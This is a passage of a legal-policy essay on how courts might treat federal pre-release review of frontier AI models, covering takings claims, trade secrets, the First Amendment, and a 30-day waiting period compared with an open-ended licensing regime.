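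A government lawyer would argue that developers who submit a model in order to release it make the same bargain as the pesticide maker in *Monsanto*. The developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers objected to handing over part of their crop. The Court ruled for the growers, saying that selling food isn't a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide. Which case fits a frontier model better would depend largely on what dangers the tests had found.

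Recent litigation over a California law suggests that courts will ask developers for specifics when they claim trade secrets. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that he accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but said xAI hadn't shown that its own data was uniquely sensitive compared with competitors'. A developer could show this much more easily for its weights than for a summary of its data.

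Judge Bernal also thought the law probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that such mandates may still conflict with the right not to speak. A confidential report to a reviewer should be easier to defend than a public one, because the company isn't speaking to the public on the government's behalf.

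A successful property claim usually leads to compensation, not an order blocking the law. But compensation for a leaked frontier model could run to billions of dollars, so Congress has good reason to limit what officials take away. Testers could use the model on the developer's computers without copying the weights. The statute could also let agencies use what they learn only for the review and for repairing vulnerabilities. It should let a developer contest a demand before a neutral official without first being penalized for refusing it. The Supreme Court required that opportunity for police inspections of hotel guest records in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

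### A 30-day wait and an open-ended license

Two laws could use the same hacking test but restrict release differently. Under the first, a developer must give the agency access to a covered model and wait 30 days. It may then release the model unless a judge has ordered a further delay. Under the second, the developer may not release the model until the agency grants a license, and the agency has no deadline to decide.

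The 30-day wait is much safer in court. If the benchmark wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer loses a month at most, and the agency needs only a reasonable explanation for reviewing it. Rasser expects a 30-day review to largely overlap with the testing developers already do before release, so the real delay might be shorter. A shorter delay would help the government show that the law doesn't burden more speech than necessary. To extend the wait, officials have to bring a judge evidence about that particular model.

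Under the open-ended license, the agency would have to defend its test as a reason to keep a product off the market, perhaps for years. It could also avoid defending the test by not deciding. A developer can sue over unreasonable delay, but judges often give agencies a lot of time. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licensing adult businesses, the Supreme Court's lead opinion treated the lack of an effective deadline as a form of unlimited discretion. If a court regarded models as speech, a developer could probably use that case and *Plain Dealer* to challenge the license before the agency had reviewed any model.

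A license could survive if courts decided that models are functional products, like drugs and aircraft. Nobody can be confident they will while the Supreme Court decides whether to hear *Defense Distributed*. Congress could improve a license's chances with a firm deadline, narrow criteria, written findings and quick review by a judge, but each change would make it more like the 30-day wait.

The safer law protects less, because the agency may not recognize a dangerous ability before the 30 days run out. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a judge grant a short extension when a test has produced a specific warning sign, such as the model taking over a well-defended network, and the agency needs time to confirm it. Congress should also specify that the statute's parts are separable, so that if a court struck down the power to delay a release, developers would still have to give the agency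 access to their models.
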